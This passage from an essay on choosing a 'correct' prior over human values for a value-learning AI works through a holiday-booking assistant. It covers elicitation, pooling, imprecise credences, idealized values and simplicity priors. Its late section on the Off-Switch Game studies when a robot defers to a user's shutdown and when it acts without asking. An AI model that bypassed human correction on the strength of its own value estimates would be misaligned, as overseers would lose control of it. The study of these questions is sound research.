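A machine with the normal curve will dismiss any evidence that the new holiday is worth 10 more than the lake, while one with the Cauchy curve will take such evidence seriously. The designer said nothing that settles which curve to use, and a machine that searches for the highest estimate will spend much of its time on the extreme cases where the two curves differ.

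The remedy in the literature is feedback, in which the statistician shows the expert what the curve implies and asks whether she wants to revise her answers. The statistician often shows her the points that divide the curve into three equally likely parts. But those points are nearly the same for all three curves, and few people could say whether they believe 0.58 or 0.64. The statistician could ask about the extremes directly, but people are bad at judging small probabilities. When O'Hagan asked course participants for an upper limit on the length of a taxi journey, their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a limit they were 95% confident of or one they were "almost sure" of. The sample was small, but other studies support the result, and in some of them people's 95% ranges contained the truth only 65% of the time. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal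 distributions* concludes that feedback can't make experts' judgements more precise than they are.

When people spread probability over a list of hypotheses, they tend to spread it too evenly, so the result depends on how the list is divided. O'Hagan asked one group how likely China was to win fewer than 60 medals at the next summer Olympics, and the average answer was 7.7%. For another group he split this category at 50, and the two parts added up to 10.4%. He calls this result supportive but not conclusive. A designer who divides "wants rest" into "wants quiet" and "wants comfort" may well give rest more weight than before, though she has learned nothing new about travellers.

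Much of what she knows will also be about how values go together. She may be sure that comfort matters far less to people who are lonely, yet never mention it because nobody asked. Ten yes-or-no features of a person's values can combine in 1,024 ways, and a full account of the designer's beliefs about them needs 1,023 probabilities. That is too many to ask her for, so in practice she assumes that most features are independent, and her knowledge of how they are connected never reaches the machine.

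The designer may also have fewer existing credences to record than this standard assumes. *Uncertain Judgements* (O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues, 2006) reports that probabilities aren't numbers already in the expert's head. Psychological research suggests that people form them "on the fly" when questioned, and that their answers depend heavily on context. *Whose Judgement?* similarly observes that the process of asking often constructs preferences. If the designer had no credence of 0.6 until somebody asked, her answer of 0.6 can't be faithful to an earlier credence. The most she can claim is that she would stand by the number after thinking about it carefully.

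### A robot that ignores 49.9%

If a prior faithfully recorded the designer's credences, the designer should accept whatever the machine does with it. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) tests this with a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn, the robot can stay put or move one square. It assigns 50.1% probability to a reward function that gives 1 for every turn on the left square, and 49.9% to one that gives 1 for every turn on the right square. It has no way to learn which is correct, so it goes left and stays there forever, for an expected reward of 0.501 per turn. Dividing its time equally between the two squares would yield 0.5 per turn, minus the reward missed while crossing the middle.

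Armstrong argues that the robot is behaving optimally, although it looks like a textbook Goodhart failure for a difference of 0.2 percentage points to make the right square irrelevant. He thinks even someone who cared only about the right square should agree. Suppose she has to choose the robot's rule before she learns the probabilities, and thinks the right square is equally likely to be the more or the less probable one. If the robot always stays on the more probable square, she has an even chance of getting all of its time, which is worth 0.5 per turn on average. If it divides its time, she gets less than 0.5, because it loses time crossing between the squares. She will regret the rule only if she later learns that the right square was less probable. Beforehand, a rule of staying on the less probable square, or on one picked at random, would suit her equally well, but she should reject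 a rule that divides the time.

Armstrong says the result still looks wrong because we know things about our own values that the example leaves out. In particular, most of what we value has diminishing returns, so twice as much friendship would not make up for a universe with no fun. He therefore changes the rewards so that, after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). This value falls slowly, and is still about 0.13 after a thousand turns, but the decline is enough to change the robot's behaviour completely. Armstrong shows that if the robot discounts the future at any rate, and gives each reward function any probability above zero, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares forever. For example, if it is 90% confident in the left square, and we ignore discounting and the cost of crossing, a first turn on the right becomes the better choice after about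 3,000 turns on the left.

The available options matter too. Armstrong adds a square that gives a reward of 0.7 per turn if the left-hand reward function is correct and 0.5 if the right-hand one is. The original robot, with linear rewards and a credence of 50.1%, now settles on that square, where its expected reward is 0.60. If the extra square instead gives 1.5 under the left-hand function and −0.1 under the right-hand one, the robot still chooses it, for an expected 0.70, although it would do better to stand still if the right-hand function were correct.

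Armstrong concludes that we needn't unduly fear Goodhart failures if the designer maximizes the whole mixture rather than just its most probable member, puts the reward functions on a common scale, accounts for any diminishing returns, and includes the ideal reward function without penalizing it. He thinks the last condition is the hardest to meet. People's real values are probably complicated, and a prior that favours simple hypotheses will underweight them. The bargain over the robot's rule then fails too, because it relied on each square having an even chance of being the favourite.

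A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone could infer the exact shape of the diminishing returns, and suspected that if the designer averaged over several shapes, the ones with the slowest-diminishing returns would dominate. Armstrong replied that the designer should rescale them, which again requires her to choose units. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the example rules out learning. A robot that could find out more about the true reward would almost always do worse by treating its current mixture as a fixed target, and Armstrong agreed.

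### Writing caution into the mixture

Armstrong's earlier essay *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* shows in more detail how extra information makes an agent careful. In its example, there are 1,005 things that people might care about. The agent knows five that they do care about, and it knows that they care about 100 of the other thousand, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and each thing increases with the square root of what the agent spends on it. Some of the thousand need 40 times the usual investment.

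If the designer tells the agent to maximize the average of the five known things, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. If she tells it to maximize the expected average of all 105 things that people care about, it spends a little on the others but almost nothing on the expensive ones. Finally, suppose she believes human value is fragile, so that an outcome is only as good as the worst of the 105. When only a few things are expensive, the agent bets that people don't care about those. With 40 expensive things, this bet has less than a 2% chance of winning, so the agent raises everything it can. It is still maximizing expected utility, and its caution comes from what the designer wrote into the utility function.

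Armstrong later turned this into a general argument against cautious decision rules, such as choosing the action whose worst score under any hypothesis is highest. Anyone who recommends this rule must have a reason to expect it to do better than averaging. That reason will be some knowledge about values or the options, which the designer can add to the mixture and weigh against other considerations. Suppose that one of 1,024 things is essential, so that losing it would destroy everything of value, but the agent doesn't know which one. An agent that averages will treat losing any one of them as a loss of about a thousandth of the total value, while an agent that follows the worst-case rule will treat it as the loss of everything. If one of them is already gone, the worst-case agent will sacrifice nearly all the remaining value for a tiny chance of getting it back. Armstrong grants that cautious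 rules might be safer in practice if people are bad at writing down what they know.

This argument is hard to fault by the standard of the designer's own credences. If she understands exactly what the machine will do and still objects, the mixture has failed to capture something she believes or wants. She can therefore test the mixture by working out what the machine would do in imagined cases, though she can't test cases she doesn't think of. When a result appals her, she can ask what she forgot.

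All this assumes a faithful record, and Demski objected in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that no working machine will contain one. A defender might answer that the prior only has to be broad, because it can be worse than our true uncertainty only by giving the correct hypothesis too little weight. Demski and Armstrong disagreed about how much weight is enough. Armstrong argued that Demski's threshold of one half applies only if the true utility function is roughly linear in resources. If it falls steeply whenever some key variable is lost, an optimizer of the mixture will probably protect that variable even when the true function has less weight than that. Demski preferred to argue that hypotheses get their weight by generalizing from the same data, so they agree on a good deal and it is hard to satisfy most of them while failing one completely, though he didn't think this was quite enough.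 Both accept that extra information reduces Goodhart failures, but neither claims to have shown that it eliminates them.

Armstrong's argument is weaker when the designer is cautious because she distrusts her own record of her credences. In *quantilization*, an agent picks at random from its better actions instead of taking the very best. This appeals to Demski because it allows more optimization as the agent becomes more certain of the utility function. The designer might want to limit optimization in this way because she knows that the numbers in the machine only approximate what she believes. She could try to include this doubt in the prior by estimating how far off the numbers are, but the estimate would also be an imperfect record.

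### Designers who disagree

So far the machine has had one designer. Suppose it has two, Ana and Ben, whose credences that a traveller wants novelty are 0.9 and 0.1. A *linear pool* is the average of their probabilities, which is 0.5. A *geometric pool* multiplies their probabilities for each hypothesis, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to one. This also gives 0.5, since √(0.9 × 0.1) is the same for both hypotheses. (With unequal weights, the linear pool becomes a weighted average, and the geometric pool raises each designer's probability to the power of her weight before multiplying.)

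The methods give different results when the traveller chooses the new restaurant. That choice doubles the odds on novelty for anyone who uses the assistant's choice model.

| Credence in novelty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Ben | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Linear pool, formed before the evidence and then updated | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Linear pool of the two updated credences | 0.50 | 0.56 |
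| Geometric pool, in either order | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Booking the trek requires a probability above 0.6. With linear pooling, the assistant books the trek if Ana and Ben pool their beliefs before updating on the evidence and the lake if they pool them afterwards, even though the evidence is the same.

Geometric pooling avoids this, but its result depends on how finely the designers divide the hypotheses. Suppose they split the desire for rest into desires for quiet and comfort, and each holiday is worth the same under either one. Ana gives these 0.09 and 0.01, and Ben gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Their credences in novelty haven't changed, but the geometric pool now gives novelty 0.62, and the assistant books the trek before it sees any evidence. The linear pool stays at 0.5. Geometric pooling also lets any designer remove a hypothesis from the support by giving it a probability of zero, however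 confident the others are in it.

According to O'Hagan, Simon French identified two reasonable consistency criteria that no fixed pooling rule can satisfy together. O'Hagan also raises a question that is awkward for any subjectivist: "Whose probability distribution is this?" A pooled prior matches neither Ana's credences nor Ben's, and there is no third person whose credences it could match, so it can't be correct if correctness means matching the designer's credences.

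Designers could also agree on a prior through discussion. In SHELF, a protocol for eliciting expert judgement, the experts reveal their private judgements, debate them, and then agree on a distribution. This lets them share what they know, but the loudest or most senior person may dominate, and the wish to agree can make the group overconfident. O'Hagan doubts that a group has beliefs at all when its answer is more compromise than consensus. SHELF therefore has the experts look for the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold, which already moves the standard away from what any designer actually thinks.

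The designers could also give more weight to whoever has the better record. Roger Cooke's protocol does this by scoring experts on questions whose answers the facilitator knows. In tests on further questions of the same kind, these weights did better than equal ones. Ana and Ben could be scored on how well they predict which restaurants people choose, but nobody has a set of known answers about what people value to score them against.

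### Beliefs too vague for one number

A designer may have no single number even after careful questioning. Some statisticians and philosophers would let her use a *set of priors*, often called imprecise credences. Suppose she can say only that the probability of novelty is between 0.5 and 0.8. The trek's expected utility then ranges from 5 to 8, and the lake's is 6. The maximality rule excludes an option only if some other option is better under every prior in the set, so it excludes neither the trek nor the lake.

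She needs a further rule to choose between them, and the obvious ones give different answers. If she wants the highest guaranteed expectation, she books the lake, which gives 6, while the trek might give only 5. If she wants to limit the most she could lose by choosing wrongly, she books the trek, because it can fall short of the lake by at most 1, while the lake can fall short of it by 2.

O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) reject sets of priors on principle, arguing that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. People who share this view can treat vagueness as more uncertainty and put a distribution over it. If the designer spreads her belief evenly from 0.5 to 0.8, the average is 0.65 and the machine books the trek. They can add that a set also requires precision, because somebody still has to say why it stops at 0.5 and not at 0.48. But an even spread is itself a definite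 opinion, and the designer may not hold it.

Many people defend single priors by saying that agents who use them do better. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) responds to the claim that imprecise agents are "outperformed", and argues that appeals to good performance settle very little.

The best-known argument appeals to sure losses, like that of the incoherent designer who paid $1.20 for at most a dollar. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept that nobody should follow a plan certain to turn out worse than another. But the theorems show only that an agent who avoids such plans behaves as if it had some prior. They don't show which prior, or that the agent must use one to decide. It can keep a set of priors, rule out whole plans with a version of maximality, and pick any plan that remains. The single prior that would explain its behaviour in retrospect may have nothing to do with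 its beliefs.

Another argument for single priors is based on long-run results, since some learning methods approach the best possible performance with enough data. These guarantees hold only if the agent can see how well it did and try again after a mistake. A system that acts on people's values may be unable to do either. A good record so far is not enough either, because it supports a method only if the same mechanisms will operate in the new case. The designer needs a credence about how likely that is, and if her credences are indeterminate on this point, she has no fixed distribution under which one method does better on average. The claim that single priors perform better therefore depends on the determinate beliefs it was meant to justify.

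In the discussion of the essay, one critic asked what happens if an agent with a set of priors recalculates at every step which plans are permissible. The authors agreed that it could end up with a sequence of actions that was worse than another from the start, unless it also excluded plans that its original set of priors had ruled out. They think this extra step is acceptable, but a designer would have to build it in.

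A more hopeful reply for the designer is that a set of priors can fail to settle which action is best and still decide between plans. The critic's example was about whether to recommend donations to some cause. Someone with no idea whether the cause does good can still prefer investigating it and following the evidence to making no recommendation. Similarly, suppose the holiday assistant watches one restaurant choice before booking, then books the trek for those who choose the new restaurant and the lake for the others. If p is the prior probability of novelty, this plan is worth 3.6 + 5.6p. That is more than the lake's 6 for every p above 0.43, and more than the trek's 10p for every p below 0.82. The plan therefore beats both fixed bookings under every prior from 0.5 to 0.8, and the designer doesn't need to narrow her beliefs further. Clifton and DiGiovanni answer that real research has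 side effects, which can make doing it impossible to compare with not doing it. This objection doesn't apply to the assistant's observation, which has no side effects, but it could well apply to a machine whose enquiries change the people it is learning about.

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that reasons for preferring one prior to another must come from principles that people find compelling in themselves, such as giving less weight to more complicated hypotheses. They favour suspending judgement where these principles give no answer. A designer who accepts any such principle can no longer call her prior correct merely because it records what she believes, since her beliefs might violate the principle.

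## What an ideally informed human would believe

A designer's credences may result from ignorance, bad reasoning or haste. A stricter proposal is that a value prior is correct if it matches the credences a human would hold with full information, no errors of reasoning and plenty of time to reflect. By this standard, a prior could be wrong even if every living expert agreed on it.

### Idealized credences and idealized values

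Idealization can enter the problem in two places. *Idealized credences* are what someone would believe about people's values if he knew more and reasoned better. On the proposal above, they set the weights pᵢ. *Idealized values* are what a person would want if she herself knew more and reasoned better. On a popular family of theories, they determine which hypothesis uᵢ is true. Suppose the holiday assistant's traveller thinks she cares most about novelty, but has never had a quiet week and would care more about rest once she had tried one. On those theories, hypothesis 2 (rest) is true of her. Someone who knows a lot about travellers, but doesn't know this about her, might reasonably think novelty more likely.

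But a believer with full information also knows this fact, so he gives hypothesis 2 a probability of one, and the agent has no other hypothesis to weigh. To leave room for uncertainty, the proposal has to specify what the believer doesn't know. Suppose that one traveller in five values novelty, and that this traveller does not.

| What the believer knows | His credence in novelty |
|---|---|
| The share of travellers who value novelty | 0.20 |
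| Also that this traveller chose a new restaurant once | 0.33 |
| Also that she did so twice more | 0.67 |
| Everything about her | 0 |

The believer reasons perfectly in every row, so we can't choose a row by the quality of the reasoning. But the believer clearly must not know anything that the machine will later observe, or the machine will count it twice. If this traveller chooses a new restaurant twice, a machine that starts at 0.2 ends at 0.5 and books the lake. If the designer instead starts the machine at 0.5, the credence of a believer who already knew about both choices, it ends at 0.8 and books the trek.

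The most natural cut-off is what the designer knows when she builds the machine. The believer then has the same evidence as the designer and differs from her only in drawing the right conclusions from it. This standard is sensible, but it no longer involves full information.

A believer who reasons perfectly can also know too much. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a machine that starts with a detailed model of a person's mind and calculates what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. If this calculation defines her values, a machine that has the model but hasn't finished the calculation is uncertain only about the result. A perfectly coherent believer with the same model can't share that uncertainty, because the laws of probability require him to be certain of every logical consequence of what he knows. So the proposal needs to limit his reasoning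 as well as his information, and there are many places to set the limit.

### Does the evidence settle on one prior?

Even if the believer has the designer's evidence and we have agreed on how far he can reason, the standard picks out a single prior only if that evidence supports a single set of credences. The philosopher Timothy Williamson's notion of *evidential probability* would supply one. It starts with a distribution P that measures how plausible each hypothesis is before any investigation. The probability of hypothesis h for a person is then P(h | E), where E, the person's total evidence, is everything they know. If Ana and Ben know the same things, and she gives novelty 0.9 while he gives it 0.1, at least one of them has misjudged the evidence. But Williamson gives no formula for P, so they can't calculate which of them is wrong, or whether both are.

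The *uniqueness thesis* is the claim that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any proposition. Roger White defended it in 2005 with an argument about arbitrariness. Suppose the evidence permitted someone to believe either that the traveller wants novelty or that she doesn't. Instead of weighing the evidence, he could take a pill that gave him one of the two beliefs at random. Either belief would be rational, yet nobody thinks this is a good way to find out what she wants. Another argument starts from the practice of criticizing one another's beliefs as irrational. If everyone who reasons well from the same evidence reaches the same conclusion, this practice helps people rely on one another's conclusions without repeating the reasoning.

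Philosophers who reject uniqueness are called permissivists. *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”* (2012) reconstructs White's arguments and concludes that they fail. A common reply to the pill is that people reason by different standards, such as how much weight to give to simplicity or surprising data. Someone who thinks his own standards tend to lead to the truth has a reason to follow them and refuse the pill, and he can still accept that another reasonable person has different standards. If this reply is right, White's argument shows at most that one person can't treat two opposite answers as equally good, so Ana and Ben may both be rational.

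*Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?* (Willard-Kyle, 2016) argues that people with the same evidence but different interests needn't endorse all the same hypotheses. This seems less relevant to a machine. Two people could agree that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.7 and differ only over whether that is enough to accept it, but the machine uses the probability itself and never has to accept the hypothesis.

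Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, raises a different problem for permissivists, about how a person's credences fit with her opinions about which credences are rational. Suppose any credence in novelty from 0.4 to 0.7 is rational, but nobody is sure exactly where the range ends. Someone at 0.7 has to suspect that her credence is too high to be rational, and 0.6 would look safer to her. If that makes 0.7 irrational, the range was narrower than we supposed, and the same argument applies to its new edge. A permissivist could answer that someone whose own standards still favour 0.7 has no reason to change her credence just because it might be irrational.

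If the permissivists are right, the standard allows more than one prior, and the designer needs a further rule to choose among them. If White is right, there is only one correct prior, but she still has to find it.

### Indifference and simplicity

The oldest rule for finding it is the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Suppose travellers care about both novelty and rest, in different proportions. Let w be the weight a traveller gives to novelty and 1 − w the weight she gives to rest. The trek is then worth 10w to her and the lake is worth 6. The two original hypotheses are the extreme cases w = 1 and w = 0.

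A believer who knows nothing about w could spread his credence evenly from 0 to 1. But log₁₀(w/(1 − w)) describes the same travellers equally well, so he could instead spread his credence evenly over its values, say from −3 to 3. This range runs from travellers who weight rest a thousand times as heavily as novelty to those who do the opposite.

| | Even over w | Even over the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
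| Probability that w is below 0.1 | 10% | 34% |
| Probability that w is between 0.4 and 0.6 | 20% | 6% |
| Average w | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average w after one new restaurant | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Before the assistant sees any evidence, this difference doesn't affect the booking. The trek's worth is proportional to w, so only the average of w matters. That average is 0.5 under both priors, and the assistant books the trek only if it is above 0.6. Suppose the traveller's chance of choosing the new restaurant rises steadily from 40% when w is 0 to 80% when w is 1. After seeing the traveller choose the new restaurant, an assistant with the even spread over w still books the lake, while one with the even spread over the logarithm books the trek. The same evidence moves the second assistant's average further because its prior puts more credence on values of w near 0 and 1, where travellers' behaviour differs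 most.

The believer knows nothing that favours novelty over rest, and this symmetry justifies an average of 0.5. It can't fully defend indifference, because both priors are symmetric in this way and still lead to different bookings. The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a rule that gives the same prior however one relabels the hypotheses. The rule calculates the prior from the choice model, so the prior depends on what kind of behaviour the machine will watch. A machine that will watch the traveller's restaurant choices could therefore start with different credences about her values from one that will watch what she reads. That is hard to accept if the prior is meant to express what the evidence supports.

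The other well-known rule favours simplicity by giving each hypothesis a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of its shortest description in some formal language. It also gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer could represent. If the language has a short word for novelty, hypothesis 1 might take 5 bits and hypothesis 2 might take 8, so the odds on novelty are 8 to 1 and the assistant books the trek. If the language instead has a short word for rest, the lengths could be reversed, and the assistant would book the lake.

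Defenders of simplicity priors point out that this dependence has a limit. If both languages can express any computation, a fixed program can translate one into the other, so a hypothesis is never longer in one language than in the other by more than the length of the translator. But this limit can still allow large differences in weight. Lengthening a hypothesis by 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters, divides its weight by about 10³⁰. In the assistant's original choice model, where each new restaurant doubles the odds on novelty, the assistant would need to see a hundred such choices to make up for this, which is longer than the traveller wants to wait for her holiday.

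It is also unclear why a simpler account of what somebody values should be more likely to be true. Simple hypotheses have a record of success in physics, but not for values. Armstrong also worries that a preference for simplicity will underweight people's real values. Yudkowsky thinks that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and gives the example of a utility function with 245 components, of which a designer writes down only ten. Even if each component took just one bit to describe, a simplicity prior would favour the ten-component version by 2²³⁵ to 1, or more than 10⁷⁰ to 1.

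A designer could choose a language in which the things people care about have short descriptions, and this might well give a better prior. But her choice would depend on what she knows about human beings, and the rule was supposed to determine her prior before she used that kind of knowledge.

### Theories that define values by idealization

A credence in the hypothesis uᵢ can't be accurate unless something would make uᵢ true. Many philosophers would say that what the person would want under ideal conditions makes it true. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of asking people who have experienced both options which one they prefer. He also quotes Henry Sidgwick, who held that the desirable is what someone would desire with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like.

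Peter Railton's version is among the most influential. As Rosati (1995) quotes him, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors in thinking. The idealized person advises the actual one, so he doesn't have to want the same thing for himself. For example, a fully informed traveller would have no use for a guidebook, but would want her actual self to have one.

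Other versions idealize the person differently. Murphy (1999) notes that Richard Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts, while Railton and Sidgwick require full information. Murphy also notes that, of the three, only Railton asks what the person would want herself to want. Brandt accepts the desires that survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, which Loeb (1995) describes as roughly the greatest possible criticism by facts and logic. David Lewis, according to Sobel, requires completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Michael Smith appeals to what people would want if they were fully rational, and expects fully rational people to agree.

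On Railton's theory, one person's good may have little in common with another's, so a designer's prior needs to include credences about each person the machine will serve. If Smith is right, ideal reflection would lead people to agree on at least some questions, and evidence about one person on those questions would also be evidence about everyone else.

Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a powerful AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, and then act where those wishes agree. He distinguished three ways the result may be unclear. *Spread* means that the extrapolation could come out in several ways. *Muddle* means that the person's wishes contradict each other. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

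Spread is an exception to the claim that full information leaves nothing to weigh. Yudkowsky's example is someone with a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, because of events that may be random, unknown or too hard to compute. If the events are truly random, even an observer with full information about the present would assign this outcome a probability of 0.3. The same could hold for a person's idealized values, if chance events during her reflection would determine which values she reached. But if the reflection is purely hypothetical, those chance events never happen. The 0.3 is then the share of possible reflections that lead to one set of values, and nothing makes that set, or any other, her true values.

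Yudkowsky didn't suggest maximizing an average over the possibilities. Suppose there is an 80% probability that humanity's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. An agent that maximizes the average would start making cheesecakes if that value was large enough. Yudkowsky thought the 80% probability might not be a reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but was probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He also thought that if the result was too chaotic, a young AI should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Later in the same essay, he moved his rules about how much agreement an action needs out of the AI's starting design, because he worried that they would make early mistakes hard to undo. But he still treated spread as a reason to leave decisions open, so a designer who agrees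 with him needs more than a correct set of weights.

### Which idealization counts

David Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, questions whether anyone who thinks that wants make things good has a reason to idealize those wants. People who want to know the time have a reason to keep a watch's battery charged, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, it could never be wrong. Enoch argues that wants raise the same problem. If something is good for a person because she wants it, her actual wants should be enough. If her idealized wants are only a better guide to what is good for her, then something other than her wants makes it good.

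Enoch's question of why we should idealize is easy to answer for credences. The believer's credences are about what the traveller values, which doesn't depend on those credences, so better information makes them a better guide. But this applies equally to every further piece of information, so it gives the designer no reason to stop before the believer knows everything.

Sobel defends idealizing values too. He argues that a desire based on a false impression of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option. He compares idealization to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleanses the person's palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry for each and varies the order, all without needing a view about which flavour ought to win. Similarly, a designer could prefer whichever idealization gives the most accurate impression of what each option is like. Enoch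 wasn't persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel accepts that his defence is weaker to the extent that no idealization can give a perfect forecast, and he had argued in 1994 that none can. Somebody couldn't learn what each of her possible first kisses would be like by trying them all, because she would no longer experience the later ones as someone who had never been kissed. For the same reason, the traveller may judge a quiet week differently depending on whether she imagines it before or after the trek. The tester can vary the order to see whether it matters, but if it does, he still has to decide which order counts.

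Rosati doubts that a fully informed person has the authority to decide what is good for the actual one. In Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, her argument is that theories granting this authority identify people with their current motives, which may conflict with their ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that people's ideals are themselves among their motives. Yudkowsky also includes ideals. He imagines Fred, who hates Steve and wants to kill him, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to stop hating anyone. Yudkowsky's extrapolation keeps this hope and discards the wish to kill. This is surely the better result, but it depends on the assumption that a desire about one's desires should prevail even when it is weaker. Sobel notes that Smith had criticized other theories for failing to justify this assumption.

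Even an adviser with perfect information has to consider the person receiving the advice. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what a fully informed self could reasonably want the actual person to want depends on how much that self could reliably tell her. On this reading of Railton, the designer needs to know both what perfect information would lead the person to want and how she could come to share the recommended desire without being irrational.

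Disagreement about procedures affects the weights in a way that more information can't cure. Suppose the designer thinks that vividly imagining both holidays would lead the traveller to favour novelty with probability 0.9, and that a month of talking it over with friends would lead her there with probability 0.3. If the designer gives imagination a weight of c and conversation a weight of 1 − c, her overall probability for novelty is

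0.9c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.6c

and the assistant books the trek only if c is above 0.5. The 0.9 and the 0.3 are credences about what would happen, and evidence can improve them. But if nothing makes one procedure the right one, c isn't a credence about any fact. It records a decision about how much influence each procedure should have. If the designer learned for certain that imagination would lead to novelty and conversation to rest, the probability of novelty would simply equal c.

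The designer could let the traveller choose the procedure, and Yudkowsky says that people's wishes should be extrapolated as they themselves would want. But the traveller may have no settled opinion about which procedure to use, or may prefer one that protects her from unwelcome facts. Asking what she would choose after idealization is circular, because we would already need a procedure to idealize her. Her approval of a procedure after undergoing it isn't enough to justify it either, because a month in a cult might well leave her in favour of cults.

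The most hopeful reply is that different procedures may give similar results. If the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8, the assistant would book the trek for any c. Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions might converge in this way, or might each lead to a different stable result. If they didn't converge, he would accept any result that gave people a good place to live.

Another reply is that procedures can give different answers about what is best but the same answer about what to avoid. Fred, whom Yudkowsky imagines as a hunter-gatherer, may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips. It is hard to think of a reasonable way to inform him that would change his mind. So a prior that put most of its weight on paperclips would be wrong by almost any standard of this kind, even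 if the standard doesn't determine one correct prior. This seems to me the strongest defence of idealized values, though it helps least when a machine has to choose between two futures that each appeal to some of the idealized people.

A more modest version of the proposal has no final procedure. People could begin with improvements that hardly anyone would dispute, such as more time, better information and freedom from threats, and then use those improvements to decide what to improve next. Only the people taking each step would need to approve it. But early steps can influence later ones, especially when they change which of a person's conflicting wishes gets more attention. Two sensible sequences of steps might therefore produce different results.

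### The believer's own prior

Even after the designer has settled what the believer knows, how far he reasons and which idealization defines the traveller's values, the believer still has to start from some prior. Reasoning without error means applying Bayes' rule correctly, but the rule only tells him how to revise his credences, not which credences to start with. Two believers who reason perfectly can therefore disagree, just as the two assistants with different priors did. If they start with credences of 0.5 and 0.05 in novelty and use the assistant's original choice model, both would book the trek only after five new restaurants, when their credences reach 0.97 and 0.63.

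Idealizing again, by having the believer start with whatever prior an ideal human would recommend, leads to a regress, because that human needs a prior too, and so does anyone who advises him. To end the regress, the designer has to accept some starting point for a reason other than an ideal human's recommendation. She might start from her own credences, or from a rule such as indifference, which requires her to choose a scale.

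As people learn more, their priors usually matter less, but they also have less uncertainty for a prior to express. The two believers come to agree about the traveller largely because they are both close to knowing what she values. When the evidence can't distinguish two hypotheses, such as a utility function and the same function with every value doubled, their relative prior weights stay the same however much the believers learn.

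Information about other people works differently. If both believers learn what a very large number of travellers value, they will agree that one in five values novelty, almost regardless of their priors. They will still be uncertain about the next traveller, and both will give a probability of about 0.2 that this person values novelty. That credence is correct because it matches how often travellers value novelty, and someone far from ideally informed could reach it by counting.

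## Facts about human psychology as the standard

The two believers at the end of the last section agreed on a probability of 0.2 because one traveller in five values novelty, which they could learn by counting. A designer might hope that facts about people could settle every value prior this way. This could mean that a prior is correct if its probabilities match the proportions of people who hold each set of values. It could also mean that a prior is correct if it matches the fact about a particular person's mind that determines which value hypothesis is true of her. A prior of 0.2 for novelty can be exactly right in the first sense but not in the second, because each traveller either values novelty or doesn't.

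### A robot built from market research

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can take an action worth an unknown amount U to its user. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the user to decide whether to switch it off. A user who makes no mistakes allows the action only if U isn't negative, so the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains on average if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the user does make mistakes, waiting is best only when the robot is uncertain enough about U. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off, because a toddler's decisions are too unreliable.

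Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then consider a designer who builds the robot for a customer she hasn't met. She knows from market research how U varies across customers, and each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of her own U. Both U across customers and the noise are normally distributed, so Bayes' rule gives a definite posterior variance. The researchers vary the variance that the robot assumes and calculate how much value it produces. Average value is highest when the assumed variance equals the true posterior variance. A robot that assumes a higher variance has a stronger incentive to wait for its user but is less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

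The holiday assistant faces a similar choice if it can propose the trek and book the lake when the traveller refuses. The trek is worth 4 more than the lake to a novelty-lover and 6 less to a rest-lover. Suppose travellers give the wrong answer 10% of the time. The assistant should then book the lake if its probability that the traveller is a novelty-lover is below 0.14, book the trek if that probability is above 0.93, and otherwise propose the trek and follow the answer.

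If one traveller in five values novelty, asking first gains an average of 0.24 over booking the lake. An assistant that starts with a 5% probability that a traveller values novelty never asks and misses this gain, while one that starts at 95% books the trek for everyone and loses an average of 4 compared with the lake. Too little confidence can also reduce the average gain. If 96% of travellers value novelty, booking the trek without asking gains 3.60 over the lake, but an assistant that assumes only 80% do will ask first and gain 3.43.

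The robot's result was guaranteed because the simulated customers came from the same distribution that defined the true posterior. As shown earlier, no rule beats using Q when Q is the standard. The example usefully adds a source for Q. "Correct" has its ordinary meaning here, because a designer who suspects that her market research is wrong can survey more customers and find out.

### Measuring how tastes vary

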